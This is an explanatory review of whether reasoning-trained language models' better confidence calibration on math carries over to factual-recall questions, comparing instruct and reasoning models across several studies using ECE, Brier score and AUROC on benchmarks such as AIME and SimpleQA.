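# Does better calibration on math carry over to factual recall in reasoning models?

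## Calibration, and how math and recall questions test it

A language model is well calibrated when the confidence it states matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. On math, code and science problems, these models are often better calibrated than models without reasoning training. Results on short factual questions are mixed, and two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, gave false answers about people more often than their predecessor o1. It is still unclear whether the improvement on math carries over to questions that a model can answer only by recalling facts.

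Two questions illustrate the difference. The first, from the 2025 AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination), asks for the sum of all integer bases $b > 9$ for which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. It appears with a model's solution in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026). In base $b$ the numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. Since $9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$, $b + 7$ must divide 56, which leaves $b = 21$ and $b = 49$ and a sum of 70. The model then checked its answer by dividing 196 by 28 and 448 by 56, and got whole numbers both times. A response in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) has 65 instead of 56 and arrives at $b = 58$. Substituting 58 into the problem reveals the error, because 529 divided by 65 leaves a remainder of 9. Substitution would not catch a solver who found 21 but missed 49, but going through the divisors of 56 again would, and both checks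 require only the problem itself.

The second question is from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). On what day did the RIAA, the trade body of the American record industry, certify Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* gold? The answer is October 23, 2018. A model can rule out many dates by reasoning that certification came after release, but it can't identify the right one that way. If training left no trace of the date, a longer chain of thought can't derive it. Further thinking might still give the model evidence about how reliable its memory is, such as whether the same date comes up again and whether other dates come up just as easily. It is much less obvious that training on math would teach a model to use this evidence.

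### From base model to reasoning model

The models in these comparisons all start as base models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Most of what a model can recall about an obscure album comes from this stage. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through instruction tuning. They fine-tune it on example prompts with good responses, then usually train it further to favor responses preferred by people or by a reward model that imitates their judgments. The result is called an instruct model and is the usual baseline.

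Reasoning SFT (supervised fine-tuning, also called distillation) trains a smaller model to reproduce, token by token, the long chains of thought that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training set had 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them long reasoning chains. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026), so nobody graded the answers they produced at this stage.

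Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does grade them. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the account of an openly documented training recipe. The model samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, a program checks the answer, and the reward is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

less a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For math the program compares the final answer with a reference, and for code it can run the tests.

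*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied the same idea at a much larger scale. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm scored each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and the reward is 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the update makes the right ones more probable. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, the question gives no signal about correctness. The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, not on stated confidence.

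The released R1 went through more training stages: supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand example traces, reinforcement learning, another round of supervised fine-tuning that included non-reasoning data, and a second round of reinforcement learning with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 therefore differs from an instruct model in several ways at once. Pairs of models that share a base and differ by one stage are more informative, where they exist.

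### Getting a model to state its confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow its answer with a phrase such as "medium confidence" or a number such as 61%, which they called verbalized probability. The alternative was to read confidence from token probabilities, but those measure how likely a particular wording is. If a claim can be phrased in twenty ways, the model may give each phrasing a low probability even when the claim itself is nearly certain.

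Later studies mostly ask the model for its confidence in the prompt. Wei and colleagues request a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason about the question, then about its own confidence, and then choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Zeng and colleagues also try asking for confidence in a second round, after the model has answered. Wei and colleagues also measure confidence without asking for it, by putting the same question to a model 100 times and taking the share of its most frequent answer.

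Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that stated confidence is sensitive to how the prompt is phrased. They also warn that it reflects both whether the model has some internal sign of its uncertainty and whether it puts that sign accurately into words. Poor stated confidence on facts could come from a failure in either. It is still reasonable to study stated confidence, because the text is all that most users see.

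### Three measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No test contains enough answers at exactly 73% to check this directly, so researchers sort the answers into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighted by how many of the $N$ answers each bin $B_m$ holds:

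$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers 90% confidence and gets 45 of those right (75%). It gives the other 40 answers 50% confidence and gets 20 right (50%). The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. This value depends on where the bin edges fall, so some studies report smooth ECE (smECE), which uses a kernel estimate instead of bins.

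The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

The score for the 100 answers is 0.226. *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. With accuracy $a$, the uncertainty part is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.2275 here and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Miscalibration adds 0.0135, and resolution, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, subtracts 0.015. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore scores above zero unless its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones completely.

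AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only that separation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. Stated confidence tends to come in round numbers, so ties are common, and each tie counts as half a win:

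$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $c^{-}$ is the confidence in the wrong one. Random confidence would score 0.5, and confidence that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones would score 1. The 100 answers score 0.63.

### What could carry over

A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.25 on a math test where it gets 65% right, and 0.84 on a factual test where it gets 6% right. Its AUROC would be 0.5 on both tests, because identical scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

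| What the model says | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 65% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Always 90% | 6% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Always 65% | 65% | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Always 65% | 6% | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 50%, as in the 100 answers above | 65% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Suppose training raises this model's math accuracy from 6% to 65%, but it still reports 90% confidence. The model is no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, yet its ECE falls from 0.84 to 0.25, which could be mistaken for a large gain in self-knowledge. Any study that finds better calibration alongside much better accuracy has to consider whether the accuracy gain alone explains the result. Using the Brier score only partly solves this problem, because it also changes with accuracy.

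The general level of confidence could carry over from math to facts. If a model learns on math to say 65% where it used to say 90%, and does the same on the factual test, its ECE there will fall from 0.84 to 0.59. This helps users because the stated confidence is less misleading, but the model has only lowered its confidence everywhere. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points to the extreme case, shown in the third row of the table, in which a model's confidence always equals its overall accuracy. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

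Discrimination could carry over too, and it is closer to what people mean by knowing what one knows. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every stated confidence leaves AUROC, which measures discrimination, unchanged. A uniform shift in confidence therefore can't be mistaken for better discrimination, as long as no scores pile up at 0% or 100%. But AUROC can also mislead, because a model that states lower confidence for obscure dates than for capital cities will score above 0.5 even if its confidence doesn't indicate whether a particular date is right.

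Abstaining, or declining to answer, also affects the other figures by changing which questions count as attempted. Suppose the model that always reports 90% confidence declines 80 of its 100 factual questions, all of which it would have missed. It is now right on 6 of 20 attempts. Its hallucination rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, drops from 94% to 14%. Its ECE over attempted questions drops from 0.84 to 0.60, though it still reports 90% every time. Zeng and colleagues compute ECE on factual benchmarks over attempted questions only, so a model's ECE can worsen when it starts answering questions it used to decline, even if its confidence on the other questions stays the same.

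### The benchmarks

The math tests use competition problems with short final answers. AIME has 30 problems a year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it and lucky guesses are rare. But a model with 65% accuracy gets only about ten of a year's problems wrong, which is few for estimating AUROC. Studies often run the contest several times for this reason, although repeated runs add no new problems. MATH500 is a sample of 500 test problems from MATH, a larger and generally easier collection of competition problems. The *Tulu 3* recipe used MATH's 7,500 training problems for RLVR, so a math benchmark can be similar to the training data. ByteDance's BeyondAIME contains 100 newly written problems meant to be at least as hard as the harder part of AIME.

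The older factual recall datasets are TriviaQA, with questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and Natural Questions, with questions from real Google searches. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes both as saturated for frontier models, but they remain useful for testing calibration. Yoon and colleagues chose TriviaQA and an unambiguous subset of Natural Questions because a chain of thought barely improves accuracy on them. Reasoning and instruct models therefore score about the same, which removes most of the distortion in the table above.

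SimpleQA is harder by design. Its human question writers looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong, not counting refusals. Because of this filter, models are probably more overconfident on SimpleQA than on ordinary questions. A second writer also had to reach the same answer independently, which left 4,326 questions with an estimated error rate of about 3%. When accuracy is as low as 6% and the model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals its average stated confidence minus 0.06, so it measures little besides how confident the model is.

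Haas and colleagues found incorrect labels and much repetition in the set, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and cut it to 1,000 questions. They too favored questions that leading models got wrong. A classifier marked 3.7% of the remaining questions as requiring reasoning, such as calculating the difference between two dates, so nearly all of them test recall.

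Another language model grades each SimpleQA response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. Any answer that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect, even if it is hedged, so a response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. "Not attempted" covers responses that neither contain the reference answer nor contradict it, such as "I don't know". The grade therefore records whether a model withheld an answer, but not any doubt it expressed while answering.

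Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, $2c / (2c + 2i + n)$, where $c$, $i$ and $n$ count the correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Under this formula, a guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with a better than 20% chance. This threshold is lower than the one Wei and colleagues give when they warn that the F-score favors guessing whenever a model is at least 50% sure. As a stricter alternative, they suggest a penalty of $p$ points per wrong answer. At $p = 9$, a model needs to get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero.

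The FreshQA question set includes questions whose answers change over time, so a model without search may give an answer that was right when its training data ended but is now outdated. PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about public facts about people. OpenAI has not released it, so outside researchers cannot reproduce the company's figures.

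## The same base models with and without reasoning training

Zeng and colleagues compared eight models in three sizes. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the instruct models are Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from the same two base models by reasoning SFT. Other developers then trained these distilled models further with reinforcement learning, using code problems for DeepCoder-14B-Preview and math for Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview. The largest pair is DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model, and DeepSeek-R1.

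Skywork is R1-Distill-32B with one added stage of reinforcement learning, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of what reinforcement learning does. Comparing Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-32B is less clean, because the two models had different kinds of post-training.

The math test was the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with five runs each. The science questions were the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in GPQA-Diamond and 1,500 from SuperGPQA, a broader set spanning 285 graduate disciplines. LiveBench supplied 150 logic puzzles, and the factual questions came from SimpleQA and FreshQA. Code was left out because most of the models struggled to produce a program and a confidence score in the same response. DeepCoder was therefore never tested on coding problems, the kind it was trained on with reinforcement learning. All of its results measure transfer to other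 kinds of problems, although math is much closer to code than factual recall is.

The main prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. It included a sample response with a confidence of 80%, which may have biased the scores toward that number.

| Model | Last training stage | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
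|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 6.0% | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Reasoning SFT | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 5.7% | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| DeepCoder-14B | RL on code | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 5.3% | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Reasoning SFT | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
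| Skywork-32B | RL on math | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruct | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning SFT and RL | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

Every reasoning model has a much lower ECE than its instruct counterpart on AIME, but both distilled models have a higher one on SimpleQA. Reinforcement learning on math returns the 32B model's SimpleQA ECE to the instruct model's level (0.624 against 0.623), while reinforcement learning on code barely lowers the 14B model's. DeepSeek-R1 is the only reasoning model in the table that is clearly better calibrated than its counterpart in both domains. Zeng and colleagues describe a U-shaped pattern on factual questions, in which calibration worsens with reasoning SFT and partly recovers with reinforcement learning.

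### How much of the math gain is accuracy

ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a model's average stated confidence can't be higher than its accuracy plus its ECE. All these models are overconfident, mostly by a lot, so their true averages are probably close to this limit.

Average confidence on AIME is at most 85% for Qwen2.5-32B and 90% for R1-Distill-32B. The distilled model was probably no more cautious than the instruct model. Its ECE was 0.51 lower and its accuracy 56 points higher, so the accuracy gain is enough to explain the whole improvement. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1 compared with V3 (ECE 0.43 lower, accuracy 45 points higher), and nearly true of DeepCoder compared with R1-Distill-14B (0.12 and 11 points). At 14B, reasoning SFT probably also lowered average confidence by about 6 points, since ECE fell by 0.42 while accuracy rose by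 35 points.

Skywork is the real exception. Its AIME accuracy was 14 points lower than R1-Distill-32B's, which is odd for a model with extra math training, yet its ECE fell from 0.240 to 0.183. That could only happen if its average confidence dropped from around 90% to 70% or less. This is the best evidence in the table that reinforcement learning on math lowers overconfidence on math, though it comes from one model.

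AUROC on AIME rose from 0.695 to 0.813 to 0.928 across the three 32B models, and from 0.798 to 0.942 from V3 to R1. The 32B baseline is unreliable because Qwen2.5-32B got only about 29 of its 300 AIME answers right, but AUROC also rose on GPQA-Diamond, from 0.603 to 0.798 with reasoning SFT at 32B, and on the logic puzzles, from 0.556 to 0.777. Better accuracy doesn't automatically raise AUROC, so the reasoning models' confidence does seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better on these tasks.

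Zeng and colleagues also measured how well low confidence picks out wrong answers, using the area under a precision-recall curve. This score often dropped after reasoning SFT, and on AIME it went from 0.959 to 0.753 at 32B. They suggest that the remaining errors have become harder to spot. However, the score expected from random confidence equals the share of answers that are wrong, which fell from 90% to 34%. The instruct model beat chance by 0.06 and the distilled model by 0.41, so the drop is not a sign of worse discrimination.

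On SimpleQA, AUROC hardly changes at any scale. It ranges from 0.611 to 0.632 among the 14B and 32B models, and with only two or three hundred correct answers per model, differences of that size are within sampling error. R1's 0.705 is no real improvement on V3's 0.695. On FreshQA, most comparisons show small gains. At 32B, for example, AUROC rises from 0.732 to 0.769 to 0.789.

Although SuperGPQA is a science test, discrimination followed the same pattern on it as on SimpleQA. AUROC rose only from 0.644 to 0.665 across the three 32B models and from 0.645 to 0.657 between V3 and R1, even though accuracy rose by 17 to 21 points. Yoon and colleagues describe SuperGPQA as centered on knowledge-driven reasoning. Discrimination may improve most where a model can work out and check most of the answer, but one benchmark isn't enough to establish that.

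### Refusals and the questions both models answered

The instruct models declined many more factual questions than the reasoning models. On SimpleQA and FreshQA combined, the grader marked 2,492 of Qwen2.5-32B's responses as not attempted, compared with 76 for R1-Distill-32B and 63 for Skywork. At 14B, the instruct model had 1,136 such responses and the two reasoning models had 102 and 103. V3 had 480, and R1 had 81.

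Zeng and colleagues leave questions a model declined to answer out of its ECE, so the figure for Qwen2.5-32B covers only about half of the questions, presumably the easier half, while the figure for R1-Distill-32B covers nearly all of them. A fairer test compares the models only on the questions both answered, pooled over the two benchmarks.

| Scale | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
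|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Instruct | 12.5% | 0.598 | 72% |
| 14B | Reasoning SFT | 10.5% | 0.692 | 80% |
| 14B | RL on code | 10.0% | 0.684 | 78% |
| 32B | Instruct | 17.4% | 0.591 | 77% |
| 32B | Reasoning SFT | 17.5% | 0.640 | 82% |
| 32B | RL on math | 17.1% | 0.600 | 77% |
| DeepSeek | Instruct | 27.5% | 0.496 | 77% |
| DeepSeek | Reasoning SFT and RL | 34.6% | 0.317 | 66% |

The accuracy problem nearly disappears here, at least at 32B, where all three models got about 17% right. Reasoning SFT still made calibration worse at that size, by 0.05, compared with 0.08 on all of SimpleQA. At 14B the difference is 0.09 in both cases, so refusals explain part of the gap at 32B and none of it at 14B. At 32B, reasoning SFT seems to have raised stated confidence by about 5 points on both AIME and factual questions. Accuracy rose by much more than that on AIME but not at all on factual questions,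 so ECE improved on AIME and got worse on factual questions.

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, has an ECE on shared questions that is 0.18 lower than V3's. Only 0.07 of that can come from better accuracy, and the rest comes from lower stated confidence. Users would notice that R1 is less overconfident on facts than V3, even though the two models have nearly the same AUROC on SimpleQA.

R1-Distill-32B was right on 3.7% of the questions that it answered but Qwen2.5-32B had declined, compared with 17.5% of the questions both models answered. If the distilled model's knowledge is a fair guide to what the base contains, the instruct model had good reason to decline them. R1-Distill-32B answered at least 2,400 of these questions, which added about 90 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones. Its average confidence on them was at most 75%, which is still high for questions it almost always got wrong.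 R1 again did better on the questions V3 had declined. Its accuracy was 11.4%, and its average confidence was at most 49%, compared with up to 66% on the questions that both R1 and V3 answered.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that small reasoning models may be less able to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The refusal counts alone are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the models were prompted for a best guess and not given the option of declining. A model that always answers could just be following the instruction more closely. But following the instruction doesn't explain the 75% confidence in those guesses, since a model that recognized it had little chance of being right could have said 5%.

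The R1-Distill-Qwen models started from base models, so they may never have learned to refuse. Zeng and colleagues checked this with two models made by applying reasoning SFT to instruct models. OpenThinker2-32B left 43 questions unattempted, compared with 2,492 for the instruct model of the same size, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B left 78, compared with 1,107. Reasoning SFT evidently removes refusals that instruction tuning had put in. A later section covers why this happens.

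Two other comparisons suggest that the loss is not specific to facts. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), reasoning models abstained on fewer unanswerable questions than the instruct models they were built on, even in math and science. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested six pairs of reasoning and instruct models on tasks that leave out necessary information. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and this gap was larger than in their instruct versions. A model can therefore become better calibrated on answerable math problems while getting worse at recognizing unanswerable ones.

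OpenAI's first reasoning models, by contrast, declined more questions than their non-reasoning counterparts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reprints SimpleQA results in which o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini declined 0.9%, though they answered nearly the same share correctly (8.1% and 8.6%). Training a model to reason therefore doesn't always make it decline fewer questions, although this is common in open models.

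### A second round for confidence

Zeng and colleagues repeated all their experiments with two other prompts. The results changed little when they asked the model for a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a percentage, but changed considerably when they asked for its confidence in a second round, after it had answered.

On AIME, the second round cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.752 to 0.289. If its accuracy stayed near 10%, its average confidence must have dropped from about 85% to 40% or lower. R1-Distill-32B scored 0.193 with the same prompt, so most of the gap between the two models disappeared without any reasoning training. The 14B instruct model also improved, to 0.422, but V3 only went from 0.570 to 0.502. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning SFT on math therefore depends on asking the instruct model for its answer and confidence together.

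On SimpleQA, the second round improved calibration in the two Qwen instruct models (from 0.623 to 0.506 at 32B) and worsened it in every reasoning model. R1 went from 0.324 to 0.551, worse than V3's 0.500. On FreshQA, R1 stayed slightly ahead of V3. Zeng and colleagues write that large reasoning models are consistently better calibrated on facts, but on SimpleQA this holds for only two of the three prompts.

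### Easier factual questions

Yoon and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models of roughly 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Skywork's OR1-Preview and Alibaba's QwQ were each compared with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other three were Zhipu AI's GLM-Z1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, and Alibaba's Qwen3 in thinking mode, which they compared with the same model in non-thinking mode. Their study therefore shares a sequence of models with that of Zeng and colleagues, from instruct to reasoning SFT to reinforcement learning.

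Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA (the unambiguous subset of Natural Questions), and the math and non-math parts of two difficult multiple-choice tests, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. According to the paper, the reasoning model was better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

That count needs two corrections. The full tables contain a fourth exception, since R1-Distill-32B has a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU-Pro math (0.105 against 0.094). The main tables also give QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode the same figures, to three decimals, on every measure and every question set. Two different models would not produce identical results, so one of the rows is probably a copying error, and the benchmark has at most five independent reasoning models. Their results still agree in direction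 on factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (instruct) | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Skywork OR1-Preview | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 | 47.0% | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 (instruct) | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
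| GLM-Z1 | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (instruct) | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all four reasoning models in the table had a lower ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts despite getting fewer questions right, so better accuracy can't explain these gains. The reasoning models must have stated lower confidence. Yoon and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the two highest confidence levels, while R1-Distill-32B spread its answers over more levels and was close to perfectly calibrated above 60%.

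The math results of the same study are less convincing. On SuperGPQA math, R1-Distill-32B lowered ECE by 0.115 while accuracy rose by 11 points, and on MMLU-Pro math it didn't lower ECE. Calibration improved more clearly on the non-math half of SuperGPQA, where ECE fell by 0.19 and accuracy rose by only 7 points. Even there, the model's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

The three exceptions the paper counts are all in AUROC on multiple-choice questions: GLM-Z1 on both math sets and EXAONE-Deep on non-math SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the answer options. When an instruct model's own result was among the options, it tended to state 95% confidence, and when it wasn't, the model picked the nearest option and stated 85%. They call this an unearned advantage, but the absence of the model's result from the options is a real sign of error, which open-ended recall questions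 don't provide.

The AUROC gains on factual questions vary a lot by model family. GLM-Z1 gained 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on NonambigQA, while R1-Distill-32B gained 0.013 and 0.029. When Yoon and colleagues resampled the questions, AUROC for the two Qwen-based models varied by about 0.02 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on NonambigQA, so R1-Distill-32B's gain on TriviaQA could be noise.

### Why R1-Distill-32B comes out differently

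On factual questions, R1-Distill-32B has a lower ECE than Qwen2.5-32B in one study and a higher ECE in the other. The studies used different questions and asked for confidence in different ways. Yoon and colleagues had the models choose from ten labels with probability ranges, whereas Zeng and colleagues asked for a number. Yoon and colleagues also ran a version in which the models stated a probability freely, which partly separates the effect of the questions from that of the confidence format. Each cell below lists the instruct model first, then R1-Distill-32B.

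| Study and answer format | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Change in ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, ten labels | TriviaQA | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | −0.087 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| Yoon and colleagues, ten labels | NonambigQA | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 | −0.102 | 0.720, 0.749 |
| Yoon and colleagues, free number | TriviaQA | 72.0%, 72.1% | 0.195, 0.184 | −0.011 | 0.735, 0.806 |
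| Yoon and colleagues, free number | NonambigQA | 52.4%, 47.7% | 0.374, 0.380 | +0.006 | 0.672, 0.770 |
| Zeng and colleagues, free number | FreshQA | 35.2%, 36.3% | 0.438, 0.483 | +0.045 | 0.732, 0.769 |
| Zeng and colleagues, free number | SimpleQA | 5.3%, 7.3% | 0.623, 0.702 | +0.079 | 0.615, 0.611 |

R1-Distill-32B's advantage in ECE nearly disappears when the models state a number instead of choosing a label, even on the easy questions. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 becomes worse calibrated than GLM-4, with an ECE of 0.306 compared with 0.217. Yoon and colleagues consider free numbers an inadequate way to elicit confidence, because calibration gets worse for both kinds of model. A list of ten labels presents low confidence as an option, and reasoning models seem to make more use of the list. But many users will ask for a percentage, and then the gain in ECE may not appear.

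With the format held fixed, the change in ECE gets steadily less favorable as the questions get harder, from −0.011 at 72% accuracy to +0.079 at 7%. This trend is only suggestive, because it rests on four data points from two studies that also differ in other ways. Still, format and difficulty together are enough to explain the opposite conclusions.

Difficulty also explains why ECE on SimpleQA is so high for every model. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-32B rarely outputs a confidence below 55%. This does little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where its accuracy is 73%. But a model with 7% accuracy that never went below 55% would have an ECE of at least 0.48. Qwen2.5-32B also outputs high confidence nearly all the time, so the lack of low scores better explains why ECE is high on SimpleQA than why it is higher for the distilled model.

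Other differences between the studies matter less. Yoon and colleagues required an answer and a label at the end of every response and reran the model if either was missing, so no model could improve its ECE by declining hard questions. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the test to shared questions, the gap at 32B shrank but didn't reverse. Random sampling isn't the reason either. Yoon and colleagues normally took the most probable token at each step, but when they sampled at Zeng and colleagues' temperature, R1-Distill-32B still had an ECE of 0.070 on TriviaQA and 0.194 on NonambigQA, well below the instruct model's.

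Yoon and colleagues also added a step that the other studies don't have. Because R1-Distill-32B, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely assessed their own confidence, though prompted to, they inserted the beginning of such an assessment into the models' reasoning traces. Without this step, the ECE of R1-Distill-32B was 0.063 on TriviaQA and 0.187 on NonambigQA, so the step doesn't explain the model's better calibration. But its AUROC fell to 0.763 and 0.718, just below the instruct model's 0.769 and 0.720. Sampling had the same effect, with 0.767 and 0.716. Yoon and colleagues attribute the result under sampling to the distilled model's wider range of confidence levels, which they think is a disadvantage for AUROC. This explanation is doubtful, because splitting one level into several lowers AUROC only if the new levels order the answers worse than chance would.

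With labels, R1-Distill-32B's advantage in discrimination on facts is small and easily lost. With free numbers, its advantage is 0.07 on TriviaQA and 0.10 on NonambigQA. The reasoning model does better on both datasets in all four pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested this way, by between 0.05 and 0.16. The gain is smaller on FreshQA, and there is none on SimpleQA. The gains with free numbers are the best evidence from these comparisons that reasoning models are better at ranking their answers to factual questions, and they come from the format in which the models' ECE improves least.

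It isn't clear why SimpleQA is the exception. One possible reason is that OpenAI's filter removed most of the easy questions, so a model gains little by being more confident about famous facts than about obscure ones. The remaining questions come closer to testing whether the model can tell that a particular memory is unreliable. Testing the ten labels on SimpleQA and the prompts of Zeng and colleagues on TriviaQA would settle much of this, but neither study did so.

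### Other question sets and newer models

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the calibration of four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) on benchmarks of varying difficulty. It included no instruct counterparts, so the results don't show what reasoning training changed. All four reasoning models were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge (school science) and on five subjects from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They were poorly calibrated on GPQA, SimpleQA and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require a few unstated steps of reasoning).

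The pattern follows accuracy rather than a split between reasoning and recall. The models got more than 90% right on the two sets where they were well calibrated, 10 to 20 points less on StrategyQA and GPQA, and under 40% on SimpleQA. Mei and colleagues found that ECE fell almost linearly as accuracy rose. The correlation was −1 for Gemini and close to −1 for R1 and o3-mini, although each value rests on only five benchmarks. A model that always stated 90% confidence would produce the same line as long as its accuracy stayed below 90%, and these models often stated more than 85% even when they were wrong. Their good calibration on easy tests may therefore only mean that their accuracy happened to match their usual stated confidence.

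Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not fit the trend, with a correlation of −0.69, and had the lowest ECE of the four on SimpleQA. When its accuracy fell, its stated confidence also fell, at least in part. A reasoning model can evidently be fairly well calibrated on hard factual questions, though its reasoning training may not be the cause.

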